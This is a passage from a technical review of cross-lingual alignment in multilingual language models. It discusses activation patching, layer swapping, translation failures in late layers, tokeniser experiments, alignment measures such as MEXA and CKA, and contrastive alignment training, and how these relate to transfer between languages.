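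*Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (Nonesung, Siwathammarat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three models that read text in images. The models saw each passage as a picture and answered questions about it in Thai. Copying in the last layer's state from the English version made them write mostly in Latin letters, and for 15% to 43% of the questions they had failed in Thai, the new answer at least partly matched the correct English one. When the English state came from a different question, the models still wrote mostly in Latin letters, but only 4.4% to 5.3% of the answers matched, none of them exactly.

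Nonesung and colleagues also averaged the difference between English and Thai states over 300 questions, so that it did not depend on any single question, and added this vector to the Thai states. They did the same for Hindi. This recovered a further 4.5% to 8.3% of the failures compared with adding a random vector of the same length, or 1% to 6% when they counted only exact matches. This is a better estimate of what a shift towards English achieves by itself, and it is much smaller than the effect of patching. However, the task differs from Belebele, and they used only one random vector per model.

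Ravisankar and colleagues' two experiments also examine different hidden states. They calculated DALI at the end of a premise and its ending, but patched the token after "Answer". If misalignment caused the errors, the questions that fail DALI should be the ones that a middle-layer patch corrects. They checked this for only one question, a Hindi story about a medical student. It passed DALI but failed the strict version, and only a patch at layer 30, near the output, corrected it.

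The seven Belebele languages in the patching experiment all have a good deal of digital text, so the result may not hold for a language like Kashmiri. It may also depend on model size. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) compared versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, using the logit lens to check whether the middle layers favoured answers in English or in the language of the question. The larger models leaned more towards the question's language and were more accurate. On Belebele, the languages in which the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 leaned further from English shared fewer correct answers with other languages (a correlation of −0.5), but the correlation was 0 at 32 billion parameters. On a common-sense test with ten languages, however, it stayed at about −0.9 even in the largest version. Being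 further from English is therefore not always a handicap, but it can remain one in large models.

Patching still shows that the upper layers of Llama 3.1 can use an English state from the middle of the model to answer an Italian question. The similarity between the two languages there is therefore functional as well as geometric, which alignment scores cannot establish.

### Swapping whole layers

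Swapping weights instead of hidden states avoids importing an answer, because a layer's weights do not contain the answer to the question being asked. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each to write out its reasoning in one of six languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. They then replaced a block of middle layers in each non-English copy with the same layers from the English copy.

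The altered copies still reasoned in their own language, and they scored higher on average than unaltered copies on tests of mathematics, science, knowledge and programming. For comparison, the researchers also trained copies that read and answered in each language but reasoned in English. These scored 1.9 to 3.5 points higher than unaltered copies that reasoned in the language itself. The swap closed 83% of this gap in German, 89% in French, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese. In Spanish, the altered copy scored slightly higher than the one that reasoned in English.

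The outer layers were much harder to replace. The complete English copy averaged 38% on the Swahili tests, compared with 69% for the Swahili copy with English middle layers. This fits the view that the middle layers work in much the same way for every language, while the outer layers handle input and output. However, the gains from the English middle layers were only one to three points. They show that the English copy had better reasoning layers, not that its layers improved alignment.

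### Getting the answer back into the language

The multiple-choice format hides one source of error because Llama 3.1 had to produce only the answer's letter, which was the same in every language. When a model has to write a word in Marathi or Korean, it can reach the right answer in the middle layers but fail to output it.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 and a small version of BLOOM on factual questions. When they asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model's final answer was the Chinese for Toronto. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states for a question and its English version peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers and dropped from layer 28 of 32. To check that the high values didn't just come from hidden states all pointing in similar directions, they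 also compared questions about different facts. From layer 12, the similarity fell for pairs such as the capital of Canada and the capital of Spain, but stayed high for the same fact in two languages.

They then bypassed the last layers by fitting, for each language, a linear function that maps a late hidden state directly to the final one. They fitted it only on questions that the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Some of the errors therefore arose in the last layers, after the hidden state already contained the information needed to answer.

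Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, measured how many errors arise on the way out. They asked Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages. If the logit lens showed a correct translation in any language other than the source at some layer before the last, they counted the concept as found. Their measure is

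share of errors from translation failure = (words with the concept found − words translated correctly) / words translated wrongly

If a model finds the concept for 80 words out of 100 but translates only 30 correctly, the share is 50/70, or 71%.

The share of errors made after the model had found the concept was above half for 65% of the language pairs in Aya 23 and 78% in Llama 3.1. It was highest for languages with little text, reaching 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama 3.1. The share also depended on the source language. When translating from Spanish, Aya 23 found the concept for 85% of the words, and 72% of its errors came after that step. From Telugu, it found the concept for only 25% of the words, so 18% of its errors came after that step.

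The measure probably overstates how often the model finds a concept but fails to translate it. A concept counts as found if a word for it appears in any of dozens of languages at any of nine layers, but the final translation must exactly match an entry on a list that Bafna and colleagues collected from Google Translate. A correct Marathi synonym missing from the list would count as an error. Finding the concept and translating it are also not fully separate stages. In Aya 23, the share of concepts found from the same Spanish words differed by 33 percentage points between English and Amharic as the target.

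Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a very different balance of errors in *Paths Not Taken*. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 correctly answered 21.3% of factual questions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer was the top candidate in the middle layers, but the model failed to convert it into the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer was never the top candidate in those layers.

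The studies' results differ largely because of their tasks. A word-translation prompt already contains the concept, so the model can find it easily, and most possible errors are in producing the translation. A factual question also requires the model to recall the fact, which small models often cannot do. Lu and colleagues also counted only English answers in the middle layers, while Bafna and colleagues accepted answers in any language they studied except the source language. Wang and colleagues selected questions that their models answered correctly in English, which leaves out most facts the models did not know. Because of these differences, no single figure describes how many errors arise when a model puts its answer into the output language.

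Lu and colleagues showed that the model could often translate an answer it failed to produce. When they asked it to translate the answer word, it was right 56.1% of the time. They averaged the difference between its hidden states during translation and during factual recall, and added this vector at layer 21 while it answered questions. Among questions for which it had found the English answer, the share it answered correctly in the target language rose from 39.6% to 67.7%.

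### Well aligned and badly written

An alignment score is computed from text the model reads, so for Marathi it measures how the model turns Marathi words into a vector. It doesn't measure the reverse step needed to write Marathi, which is turning a vector in the middle of the model into the right Marathi words in the right order.

An alignment score based on the maximum over layers also usually describes a stage well before the model determines its output language. On Belebele, the alignment measures that Ravisankar and colleagues used peaked between layers 5 and 14 of Llama 3.1. Qian and Scherrer found that the same model determines which non-English language to write in only at around layer 24.

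Researchers often find the same imbalance in translation. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026) reports that four models translated better from Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, than into it. It suggests that knowledge of related languages may help more with reading than with writing. Another possible explanation is that a language without a single standard form gives the model several ways to write the same sentence, and it may mix them or choose the wrong one.

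The third explanation is the tokeniser. When a language needs more tokens per sentence, the model has to make more correct choices in a row. If it chooses each token correctly with a probability of 0.99, it will write a 20-token sentence without a mistake 82% of the time, but a 60-token version only 55% of the time. Reading is not affected in the same way, because the model receives the whole sentence correctly spelled.

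## What training experiments show about where alignment comes from

It is hard to tell from a finished model why one language aligns with English better than another. A poorly aligned language usually has little training text, few tokens of its own in the vocabulary and no well-resourced relative, and any of these could be the cause. To separate these causes, researchers can train models from scratch and change one factor at a time. They can also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, to see when alignment appears. Training is expensive, so nearly all the models in these experiments have fewer than two billion parameters, compared with 7 to 70 billion in the MEXA study.

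### Dividing up the vocabulary

Von Rad and colleagues isolated the effect of the tokeniser, which learns a fixed number of tokens from sample text. The share of those tokens that serves a language is its vocabulary allocation. If the sample covers hundreds of languages, German gets a small allocation, and the tokeniser has to cut many German words into fragments. Far more German words and word parts get their own token if the sample contains only English and German.

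They trained seven tokenisers, each with about 65,000 tokens. They trained one on 419 languages, following the recipe of an earlier study, and one on 20. They trained a third on the five languages of the experiment (English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese), sampling text so that each language contributed about the same amount of content. Arabic needs 1.6 times as many bytes as English for the same content, so samples of equal size would have put it at a disadvantage. They trained each of the other four on English and one other language.

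They trained 39 models of 1.09 billion parameters with these tokenisers. Twenty-three were trained on a single language. The other 16 were trained on equal parts of English and one partner language, with one model for each combination of partner language and tokeniser condition. All the models had the same architecture, vocabulary size and source of text.

They then measured the MEXA score between English and the partner language at each of the 16 layers (0 to 15). A larger vocabulary share generally led to much higher scores in layers 0 to 8. In layers 9 to 15, scores were already high with the 419-language tokeniser. The difference appeared within the first 2 to 5 billion tokens of training and lasted until training ended at 30 billion. German first reached a score of 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokeniser and at layer 10 with the tokeniser for English and German only.

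Alignment did not always rise when the tokeniser covered fewer languages. French scored about the same with the 20-language tokeniser as with the five-language one, and Chinese scored lower with its two-language tokeniser than with the five-language one. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters covers most written Chinese. Extra tokens then go to combinations of characters, which may help less than extra word parts do in German or Arabic.

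A better tokeniser also lets a model read more. The five-language tokeniser packed 20% to 48% more text into the same number of tokens than the 419-language one, depending on the language, and the models became better at predicting text. Higher alignment could therefore be a by-product of a better model. To check this, the researchers fitted an equation to 80 checkpoints:

alignment = a + β × log(vocabulary share) + γ × model quality

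Here a is a separate baseline for each language pair. With only the number of training tokens in place of quality, β was 0.33. With quality measured by how well the model predicted the partner language, or by its accuracy on factual questions, β was between 0.24 and 0.26. About three-quarters of the effect therefore remains among models of equal quality. The confidence intervals exclude zero but are probably too narrow, because the 80 checkpoints come from only 16 models, and checkpoints of the same model resemble one another.

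Given these results, a profile that stays low in the early layers and then climbs to the height of French or German may reflect a tokeniser that cuts the language into small pieces, and the model may still represent the language well in its later layers. Poor tokenisation affects some summary scores more than others. Suppose it lowers a language's MEXA score by 0.3 in layers 0 to 8 of a 16-layer model and leaves the later layers unchanged. The mean over layers falls by 0.17, but the maximum stays the same. The default MEXA score uses the mean, so it partly measures the tokeniser.

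The experiment does not explain profiles that are low at every layer. All five languages have plenty of text, and each bilingual model trained on about 15 billion tokens of its partner language. In a language with a thousandth of that, poor tokenisation might lower alignment at the later layers too.

Harrasse and colleagues found a mechanism that would delay the climb in alignment. In their 12-layer models, they traced how features in one layer influence features in later ones for individual sentences. The tokeniser often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it had learned from equal amounts of text in all five languages. The layers up to layer 3 mainly reassembled these words, which left fewer layers for working out their meaning. The researchers examined selected sentences and did not compare tokenisers, so their work does not show how much of Arabic's lag comes from reassembly.

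### Better alignment, the same transfer

If alignment helps a model apply what it learns in English to other languages, the better-aligned models in von Rad and colleagues' experiment should have gained more from their English text. To test this, the researchers compared each bilingual model with a model that had read the same number of tokens in the partner language and no English:

transfer = (loss of the single-language model − loss of the bilingual model) / loss of the single-language model

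The loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and is calculated per byte because losses per token would not be comparable across tokenisers. Transfer is positive if the second language helped. The table gives the averages over the four partner languages after 11 billion tokens of the language under test, along with the German result from above.

| Languages in the tokeniser's sample | First layer with MEXA of 0.90, German | Transfer into the partner language | Transfer into English |
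|---|---|---|---|
| 419 | 13 | −0.19% | −2.76% |
| 20 | 12 | −0.69% | −3.08% |
| 5 | 11 | −0.68% | −2.43% |
| 2 | 10 | −0.65% | −2.29% |

Transfer into the partner languages was, if anything, slightly worse with the better tokenisers. Judging by the published intervals, any gain from using the five-language tokeniser instead of the 419-language one was at most about 0.3 percentage points. Transfer into English improved by 0.3 to 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The partner language mattered more than the tokeniser. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German and harmed Arabic and Chinese, and this order was the same with all four kinds of tokeniser. Von Rad and colleagues call the result a dissociation between alignment and transfer.

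The result is narrower than that label suggests. A bilingual model has to store two languages in the same number of parameters as a single-language model, so the figure combines any help from English with any harm from sharing space. Better alignment could have increased the help without showing up in the total. The partner languages also had plenty of text of their own. Transfer generally fell as training went on and levelled off at 8 to 10 billion tokens, which is more text than most languages can ever provide. A language with little text might gain more from alignment with English. The researchers also measured how well the models predict ordinary text, not how well a model trained on a task in English performs it in Arabic. They also tried measuring transfer by test accuracy, but the results varied so much between checkpoints that they relied on the loss.

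The better tokenisers did improve the models in other ways. Replacing the 419-language tokeniser with the five-language one raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks, corrected for guessing, by 5.2 percentage points in German and 2.3 in English. Better tokenisers also improved text prediction in models trained on a single language, even when the models compared had read equal amounts of text. Some of these models never saw English, so it cannot have caused their gains. A better tokeniser can therefore raise both a language's alignment with English and the model's performance in that language without any transfer between the two languages. Like the amount of training text, the tokeniser is a possible common cause behind the correlations between alignment and accuracy.

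The tokeniser also changed how far the two languages shared stored facts. For questions that a model answered correctly in both languages, the researchers found the 100 neurons that contributed most to the answer in each language. They then switched off one set at a time and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. Switching off neurons for any fact does some damage, so they subtracted the damage from neurons belonging to a different fact:

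sharing = (damage from the other language's neurons − baseline) / (damage from the language's own neurons − baseline)

A sharing value of 1 would mean that the other language's neurons matter as much as the language's own. Sharing with English was higher with the two-language tokenisers than with the 419-language one for French (0.56 compared with 0.34) and Arabic (0.33 compared with 0.10), but hardly changed for Chinese. It also rose for German, from 0.51 to 0.61, but this was because the damage from German's own neurons shrank faster than the damage from English neurons, which also shrank. Greater sharing of facts may not improve the prediction of ordinary text much, because few words in a typical text depend on recalling a fact.

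The experiment has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs, although the main patterns appeared across several language pairs. Every pair included English. Each script group had only two partner languages, so the difference between French and German on one side and Arabic and Chinese on the other could come from something other than script.

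### A board game in many languages

An earlier experiment with an artificial task also found alignment without transfer. In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained small decoders on records of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. Each "language" is a set of tokens for the squares, so the same game can be translated exactly into any number of languages. Given the moves so far, the model predicts a legal next move in the same language, which requires it to keep track of the board.

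To measure alignment, the researchers trained a small classifier on games in one language to read the state of each square from the model's hidden states, then applied it to games in a second language. If the model represents the board the same way in both languages, the classifier should work on both. In a typical model, the classifier was right about 96% of the time on the language it was trained on. On a second language with no tokens in common with the first, it averaged 53%, although the model had learned both languages together from 20 million games.

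Sharing a few tokens between the two languages was enough to align them. Accuracy on the second language rose to 82% with one shared token and 97% with two. Languages with different structures needed more shared tokens. When one language wrote each move as one token and the other as one to three tokens, accuracy stayed at 47% with one shared token and reached 97% with four. Two languages with no tokens in common could also align through a third that shared some with each. In a model trained on 20 languages with no shared tokens, the languages formed clusters and aligned well only with others in the same cluster.

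Real languages usually share tokens such as digits, punctuation and names, but models may not need these to align the languages. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) cites earlier evidence that models can transfer skills between languages with no tokens in common. The Othello result also suggests another reading of von Rad and colleagues' experiment. Changing a tokeniser's training text alters each language's share of the vocabulary, but it can also alter how many tokens two languages have in common, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

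To test transfer, Hua and colleagues first trained models on games that all opened with the same three moves, which left the models weak at Othello in general. They then trained the models further on ordinary games in one language and checked whether play in the other improved. With eight shared tokens, the languages were well aligned, but performance in the second language got worse. It improved only when the models read games in either language but always predicted the next move in a common third set of tokens. With the simplest pair of languages, performance in the second language then improved as much as in the first.

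A likely explanation is that the early layers turned both languages into the same board, but the later layers still had to turn the board into separate tokens for each language. Further training in one language could then improve that last step for its own tokens without helping the other language. Hua and colleagues did not test this explanation. The task is also far simpler than natural language, with fewer than 180 tokens per language, and natural text has no neutral "next word" that every language could predict. Still, the experiment shows that alignment is not sufficient for transfer.

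### Separate models with similar arrangements

Although the Othello languages failed to align inside one model without shared tokens, natural languages can become alignable even in models that share nothing. Zhou and colleagues studied this with Goldfish, a family of small decoders, each trained on one language. Their main comparison covered nine languages (36 pairs), using models with 125 million parameters, each trained on 1,000 megabytes of text. Across four collections of parallel text, CKA between the models' last layers averaged 0.76 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

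Cosine similarity would not have detected this, because the coordinates of two separately trained models do not correspond. CKA can, because it relies only on dot products between sentences of the same model. Rotating all of a model's vectors by a matrix R leaves these unchanged:

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = X(RRᵀ)Xᵀ = XXᵀ

where X is the table of sentence vectors and RRᵀ is the identity matrix for any rotation.

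If the two arrangements really match, one rotation should carry the English vectors onto the German ones. Zhou and colleagues looked for it in each pair by finding the W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

where Y holds the vectors of the translations. They fitted W on about 4,000 sentence pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. Without the rotation, the nearest vector in the other model was the correct translation 0.2% of the time, about the rate of guessing. With it, the figure was 88.7%. More flexible mappings, including a small neural network, brought the vectors closer together on average but found the right translation less often, about 81% of the time.

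The rotated vectors also matched translations best in layers 6 to 8 of 12, and the match rate for English and French was 98% at layer 8. Scores were lower in earlier and later layers, as they are in multilingual models, although the models here were never deliberately trained on a second language. A peak in the middle layers is therefore not enough to show that a model processes two languages with shared machinery. It may appear in any decoder whose early layers depend mostly on spelling and whose last layers prepare to predict the next word.

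To check that the rotated vectors carry usable information, the researchers patched hidden states from the English model into the German one. As the German model read "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" ("The capital of France is"), they replaced its hidden states for the country with the English model's rotated states for another country. In 85% of cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the other country's capital, compared with 98% when they used the German model's own states for that country and about 50% when they used random vectors. Across five target languages, the rotated states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases. The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but any rise in the probability counted as a success. The researchers also chose the starting layer for patching separately for each target language to bring out the effect, so the figures are somewhat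 inflated.

Related languages had more similar arrangements, with a CKA of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Across the 36 pairs, the best single predictor of CKA was difference in grammar, taken from a database of language features, with a rank correlation of −0.64. CKA was also higher between models that predicted their languages better, which is consistent with CKA growing with the amount of training text. The pairs are not independent, because each language appears in eight of them. The effects of grammar, ancestry and geography are also hard to separate with nine languages, most of them Indo-European.

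Web text in one language often contains some English, so the models may not have been truly separate. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines of each corpus and found at most 0.1% English in the main eight non-English ones, or about 1 megabyte per model, which is unlikely to explain the result. They also found high CKA between English and four languages with less text, but there the influence of English text is harder to rule out. The Swahili corpus was 1.5% English, or roughly 15 megabytes, which is more than the whole training text of the smallest models. Because the Goldfish models are all built alike, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. CKA averaged 0.71 for translations and 0.18 after shuffling. Wu and colleagues had already compared separately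 trained encoders in 2019 and found a linear map between them.

The similarity probably arises because texts in different languages describe much the same world, so a model that predicts any of them well needs to relate topics in much the same way. Some of the alignment in a multilingual model might therefore have developed even if the model had learned each language separately. Joint training can add a common set of coordinates, which MEXA and average cosine similarity depend on but CKA does not.

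This distinction may also explain why the Othello languages seemed not to align. A classifier trained on one language would fail on another that had the same arrangement in different coordinates. Hua and colleagues saw a small sign of this in some models, where the classifier read the second language's board almost perfectly but with black and white exchanged. They counted these cases as aligned. They did not calculate CKA or fit a rotation, so it is unknown whether the other languages also had matching arrangements. If they did, the shared tokens may have brought the languages into the same coordinates.

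The mix of languages in joint training also affects how closely the other languages align with English. In Harrasse and colleagues' small models, the overlap between the features of other languages and those of English rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the training text increased. The non-English languages still overlapped more with one another, at 89%.

### When alignment appears

In the early 2020s, researchers began to track how multilingual models change during training. In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained the smaller version of XLM-R and saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they trained simple classifiers on the vectors from the model's last layer to do tasks such as finding which words in a sentence are grammatically linked.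 They trained each classifier in one language and tested it in that language and in others.

The model learned individual languages quickly, reaching 98% of its best score for finding linked words in every language within 20,000 steps. Scores across pairs of languages took longer to reach 98% of their best, averaging 115,000 steps for that task and 274,000 for XNLI. The timing varied greatly between pairs and was hard to predict from the languages involved.

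Later in training, the final layer got worse on many tasks while lower layers improved. For matching words between English sentences and their translations, the performance-weighted average layer moved down by 1.66 layers in the 12-layer model. Layers 0 to 4 were much worse at transfer than the others throughout training. A model's layer-by-layer profile therefore depends partly on how long it trained, so two versions of the same model can have their best-aligned layers in different places. Blevins and colleagues ran the training once, and most of their test languages were Indo-European.

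Wang and colleagues later studied three sizes of BLOOM, with 560 million to 1.7 billion parameters and between four and eight usable checkpoints each. For each language, they picked the 50 coordinates of the hidden state that best revealed a grammatical feature, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. They measured alignment between two languages by the overlap of their sets. They expected overlap to grow steadily, but in the smallest model it collapsed at the last checkpoint, and in the middle-sized one it collapsed at 400,000 steps and then recovered. At those points the models could hardly transfer anything between languages and had also become worse in English. The researchers acknowledge that an error in saving the checkpoints may have caused the collapses.

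The failed checkpoints also make the link between overlap and transfer look stronger. In the two models with a failed checkpoint, average overlap and average transfer had correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 across checkpoints. In the largest model, which had four checkpoints and no collapse, the correlations were 0.40 for XNLI and 0.26 for labelling parts of speech, neither distinguishable from zero. Correlations for individual languages paired with English were more consistent, at 0.53 to 0.72 in all three models. Comparisons between model sizes also need care, because two random sets of 50 coordinates share about 5% of their members in the smallest model, which has 1,024 coordinates, but only 2.4% in the largest, which has 2,048. This chance overlap is a good part of the 7% or 8% reported for some features, and it would raise the smallest model's figures more than the largest model's.

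Newer experiments with more closely spaced checkpoints suggest that alignment starts early and keeps improving. In von Rad and colleagues' models, it generally rose throughout training, most of all for Arabic and Chinese. Consistency, which measures how similarly a model ranks the possible answers to a factual question in two languages, stabilized much sooner. For German and French, consistency with English was 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens and changed little afterwards, while alignment and accuracy continued to rise.

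*When Meanings Meet* repeated the averaging test of Dumas and colleagues at 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model of mainly European languages. In one example, the researchers inserted an average of hidden states for "mill" into a prompt asking the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, to see whether it would write *moulin* ("mill") instead. For most language pairs, inserting the average produced the right word at least as often as ordinary translation did, even early in training.

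Some of the gains from patching came from resolving ambiguity, because averaging over many languages favours the meaning they share. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and patching changed the English translation from "avocado" to the expected "attorney". Rare words often came out wrong after patching, which suggests that the model aligned them less well than common ones. Alignment also depended on how much training text a language had. The gains were largest when the output was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. The model mostly failed at ordinary translation to or from Swahili and Welsh, which were not in its training text. Cantonese was also absent, but the model translated it fairly well, probably because it is similar to Mandarin.

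In the last tenth of EuroLLM's training, the developers added text translated directly between languages other than English. Earlier translations had mainly paired those languages with English. Translation of single words then improved, especially for languages with smaller shares of the training data, such as Polish, Finnish and Estonian, and the study attributes this to the new translations. But the developers also cut English from 50% to 32.5% of the text at the same time and raised the share of high-quality sources from 9% to 34.4%. Any of these changes could have helped, and their effects can't be separated with a single training run.

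## What happens when alignment is raised on purpose

If representing another language similarly to English helps a model work in that language, training it to make the representations more similar should improve its performance. Several teams have tried this, mostly to build better models. Their results also test the alignment scores, because a measure of competence should change with competence, whatever caused the change.

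### A loss built from the score

*Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Liu and Niehues, 2025) begins with a retrieval test on two chat models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). The test measured how often the nearest FLORES sentence in another language was the correct translation, using the plain mean and the ratio margin. It covered all 1,190 directions among 35 languages, so Welsh and Thai counted as much as Welsh and English. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers but averaged under 50%, and low-resource languages reached less than half the average.

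Their main task was slot filling, which means extracting labelled details from a command, such as the time and date in "wake me up at five am this week". They trained both models on examples in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, then tested them in other languages. The languages with better middle-layer retrieval beforehand did better on the task afterwards, as the correlations for other models would suggest.

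The slot-filling training itself hardly changed alignment, even though it greatly improved Llama's performance on the task. Average retrieval accuracy over the 20 languages in the main experiment went from 39.1% to 39.4% in Llama and from 21.4% to 20.9% in Qwen. Llama's F1 score on the English test rose from 6.6 to 81.7, largely because the model learned the required output format.

To raise alignment directly, they alternated the slot-filling steps with steps on translation pairs that used a contrastive loss:

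loss(s, t) = −log( exp(cos(s, t) / τ) / Σᵥ exp(cos(s, v) / τ) )

Here s is the plain mean of a sentence's hidden states at the middle layer (layer 16 in Llama), t is the same for its translation, and v runs over the candidate sentences in the batch. The temperature τ sets how much the closest wrong candidates count. The loss is small when the translation has a much higher cosine with s than the other candidates do. This is nearly the same as the retrieval test, with the same kind of sentence vector, but in a smooth form that training can optimise.

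For slot filling, the researchers aligned English with Welsh, Japanese, Javanese, Swahili and Tagalog, the five languages in which an earlier model had done worst. They needed very little parallel text, only 264 sentences for Javanese and 371 for Swahili.

### Large changes in the score, small changes in the task

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning plus the alignment loss. In the translation experiment, the models trained on translating between English and five other languages, and the new languages were Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian. COMET is a learned score of translation quality. The figures for new languages are for translation out of English.

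| Model and task | Retrieval accuracy | Task score, languages with task training | Task score, new languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, slot filling (F1) | 39.4% → 73.2% | 76.6 → 77.0 | 60.2 → 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, slot filling (F1) | 20.9% → 20.5% | 76.3 → 77.0 | 53.5 → 55.3 |
| Llama 3, translation (COMET) | 55.3% → 84.5% | 81.5 → 81.5 | 79.6 → 80.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation (COMET) | 38.8% → 75.6% | 78.4 → 77.6 | 76.9 → 76.9 |

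In Llama's slot filling, the alignment loss closed 56% of the distance to perfect retrieval but only 9% of the 16.4-point F1 gap between the languages with task training and the new ones. Qwen improved slightly more on the new languages, although its retrieval accuracy did not change. On translation, Qwen's retrieval accuracy nearly doubled, but its translations out of English did not improve for the new languages and got slightly worse for the trained ones. The English-to-Icelandic score fell from 52.0 to 46.5. The retrieval figures for translation may be too high, because some of the training sentences also appear in FLORES.

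Liu and Niehues suggest that Qwen's retrieval accuracy stayed low in the slot-filling experiment because many low-resource languages started at 0%. The temperature in the loss, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen, may also have contributed. At 0.1, a wrong sentence with a cosine of 0.8 weighs about 400 times as much in the loss as one with a cosine of 0.2, but at 1.5 it weighs only 1.5 times as much. Retrieval succeeds only when the correct sentence scores higher than every wrong one, and Qwen's loss put little extra weight on the most similar wrong sentences. The temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's retrieval improved when it trained on translation.

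Most of the gain in slot filling came from three of the languages in the alignment data. In Llama, F1 rose by 7.2 points for Javanese, 5.4 for Welsh and 4.9 for Swahili, but by less than one for Japanese and Tagalog. Among the ten languages outside the alignment data, five improved and five got worse, for an average gain of about 0.5 points. In Qwen, F1 for Welsh rose from 27.0 to 36.5. The alignment steps therefore helped some weak languages considerably, but they also trained the model on more Welsh sentences, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that extra training from the effect of matching the sentences to English.

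Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether a higher score means that the model represents each language better. When they trained Llama with the alignment loss alone, on only German and English pairs, average retrieval accuracy over the 20 languages reached 71.9%, almost as high as with the five low-resource languages. The model cannot have learned much Swahili or Thai from German. More likely, the loss spread out vectors that had crowded together, which made sentences in every language easier to tell apart. Whitening XLM-R's vectors also improved retrieval, without any training. Liu and Niehues did not measure this crowding, known as anisotropy, so the explanation is untested.

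The best layer for alignment was also not clearly the best layer for the task. Applying the loss at Llama's last layer improved retrieval mainly in that layer, yet F1 in the new languages was 62.0, slightly above the 61.7 from the middle layer. Applying it at layer 8 lowered F1 to 58.0, below the score with no alignment loss. Liu and Niehues still prefer the middle layer, because its gains were more even across languages and it did better on translation from English into new languages. On a harder task, in which the model had to list the names in a longer text in a fixed format, alignment raised F1 by 0.5 points in the new languages but lowered it by 1.0 in the languages with task training.

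### Languages missing from pretraining

The largest gains come from languages that a model did not see in pretraining. In *Rethinking what Matters*, Nguyen, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) trained multilingual BERT and XLM-R with a similar contrastive loss, pairing English with up to 65 other languages. They then fine-tuned the models on English examples of three tasks (labelling parts of speech, finding names and judging whether one sentence follows from another) and tested them in the other languages. They ran each experiment from four random starting points.

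The best models with an alignment stage scored up to 10 points higher than models without one on low-resource languages absent from pretraining. Scores fell slightly for high- and medium-resource languages. Averaged over the tasks and languages, XLM-R rose from 58.6 to 61.9 and multilingual BERT from 55.8 to 59.0. Using a small, varied selection of languages for alignment often worked about as well as using all 65, and ten low-resource languages helped XLM-R more than ten well-resourced ones (61.1 versus 60.2).

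This pattern fits the idea that alignment matters most where it is poor. But for a language missing from pretraining, the parallel sentences are also the model's first real text, so any training on them could help. Text exposure is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because the models also improved on inference questions in ten languages of the Americas that were in neither the pretraining nor the alignment data. A control trained on the same sentences, with the pairs shuffled or with an ordinary fill-in-the-word objective, would show how much the matching itself contributes.

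The method gave mixed results in a small trial with a decoder, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 38.8 to 41.9 on part-of-speech tagging and from 56.5 to 57.8 on inference, but the score for finding names fell from 31.6 to 30.2. Nguyen and colleagues call these results inconclusive and warn that making a decoder language-neutral could lead it to answer in the wrong language.

### The direction of the training steps

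Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, studied why gains in alignment so often fail to improve transfer. They trained XLM-R further on one of four language pairs (German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh or Kazakh–Korean). For each pair they tried every combination of three objectives: a contrastive loss on whole sentences, a contrastive loss on tokens, and XLM-R's original fill-in-the-word objective. They then fine-tuned each of the 28 models on English examples of either part-of-speech labelling or topic classification, and tested it in nine languages.

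The benefit depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. When the model was frozen and only a final classifying layer was trained, the sentence loss raised topic accuracy from 72% to between 82% and 87%. When the whole model was trained on the task, accuracy was already 88% without any alignment stage, and no combination of objectives raised it by more than 1 point or lowered it by more than 4. The alignment stage therefore gave the frozen model roughly the same gain as ordinary task training.

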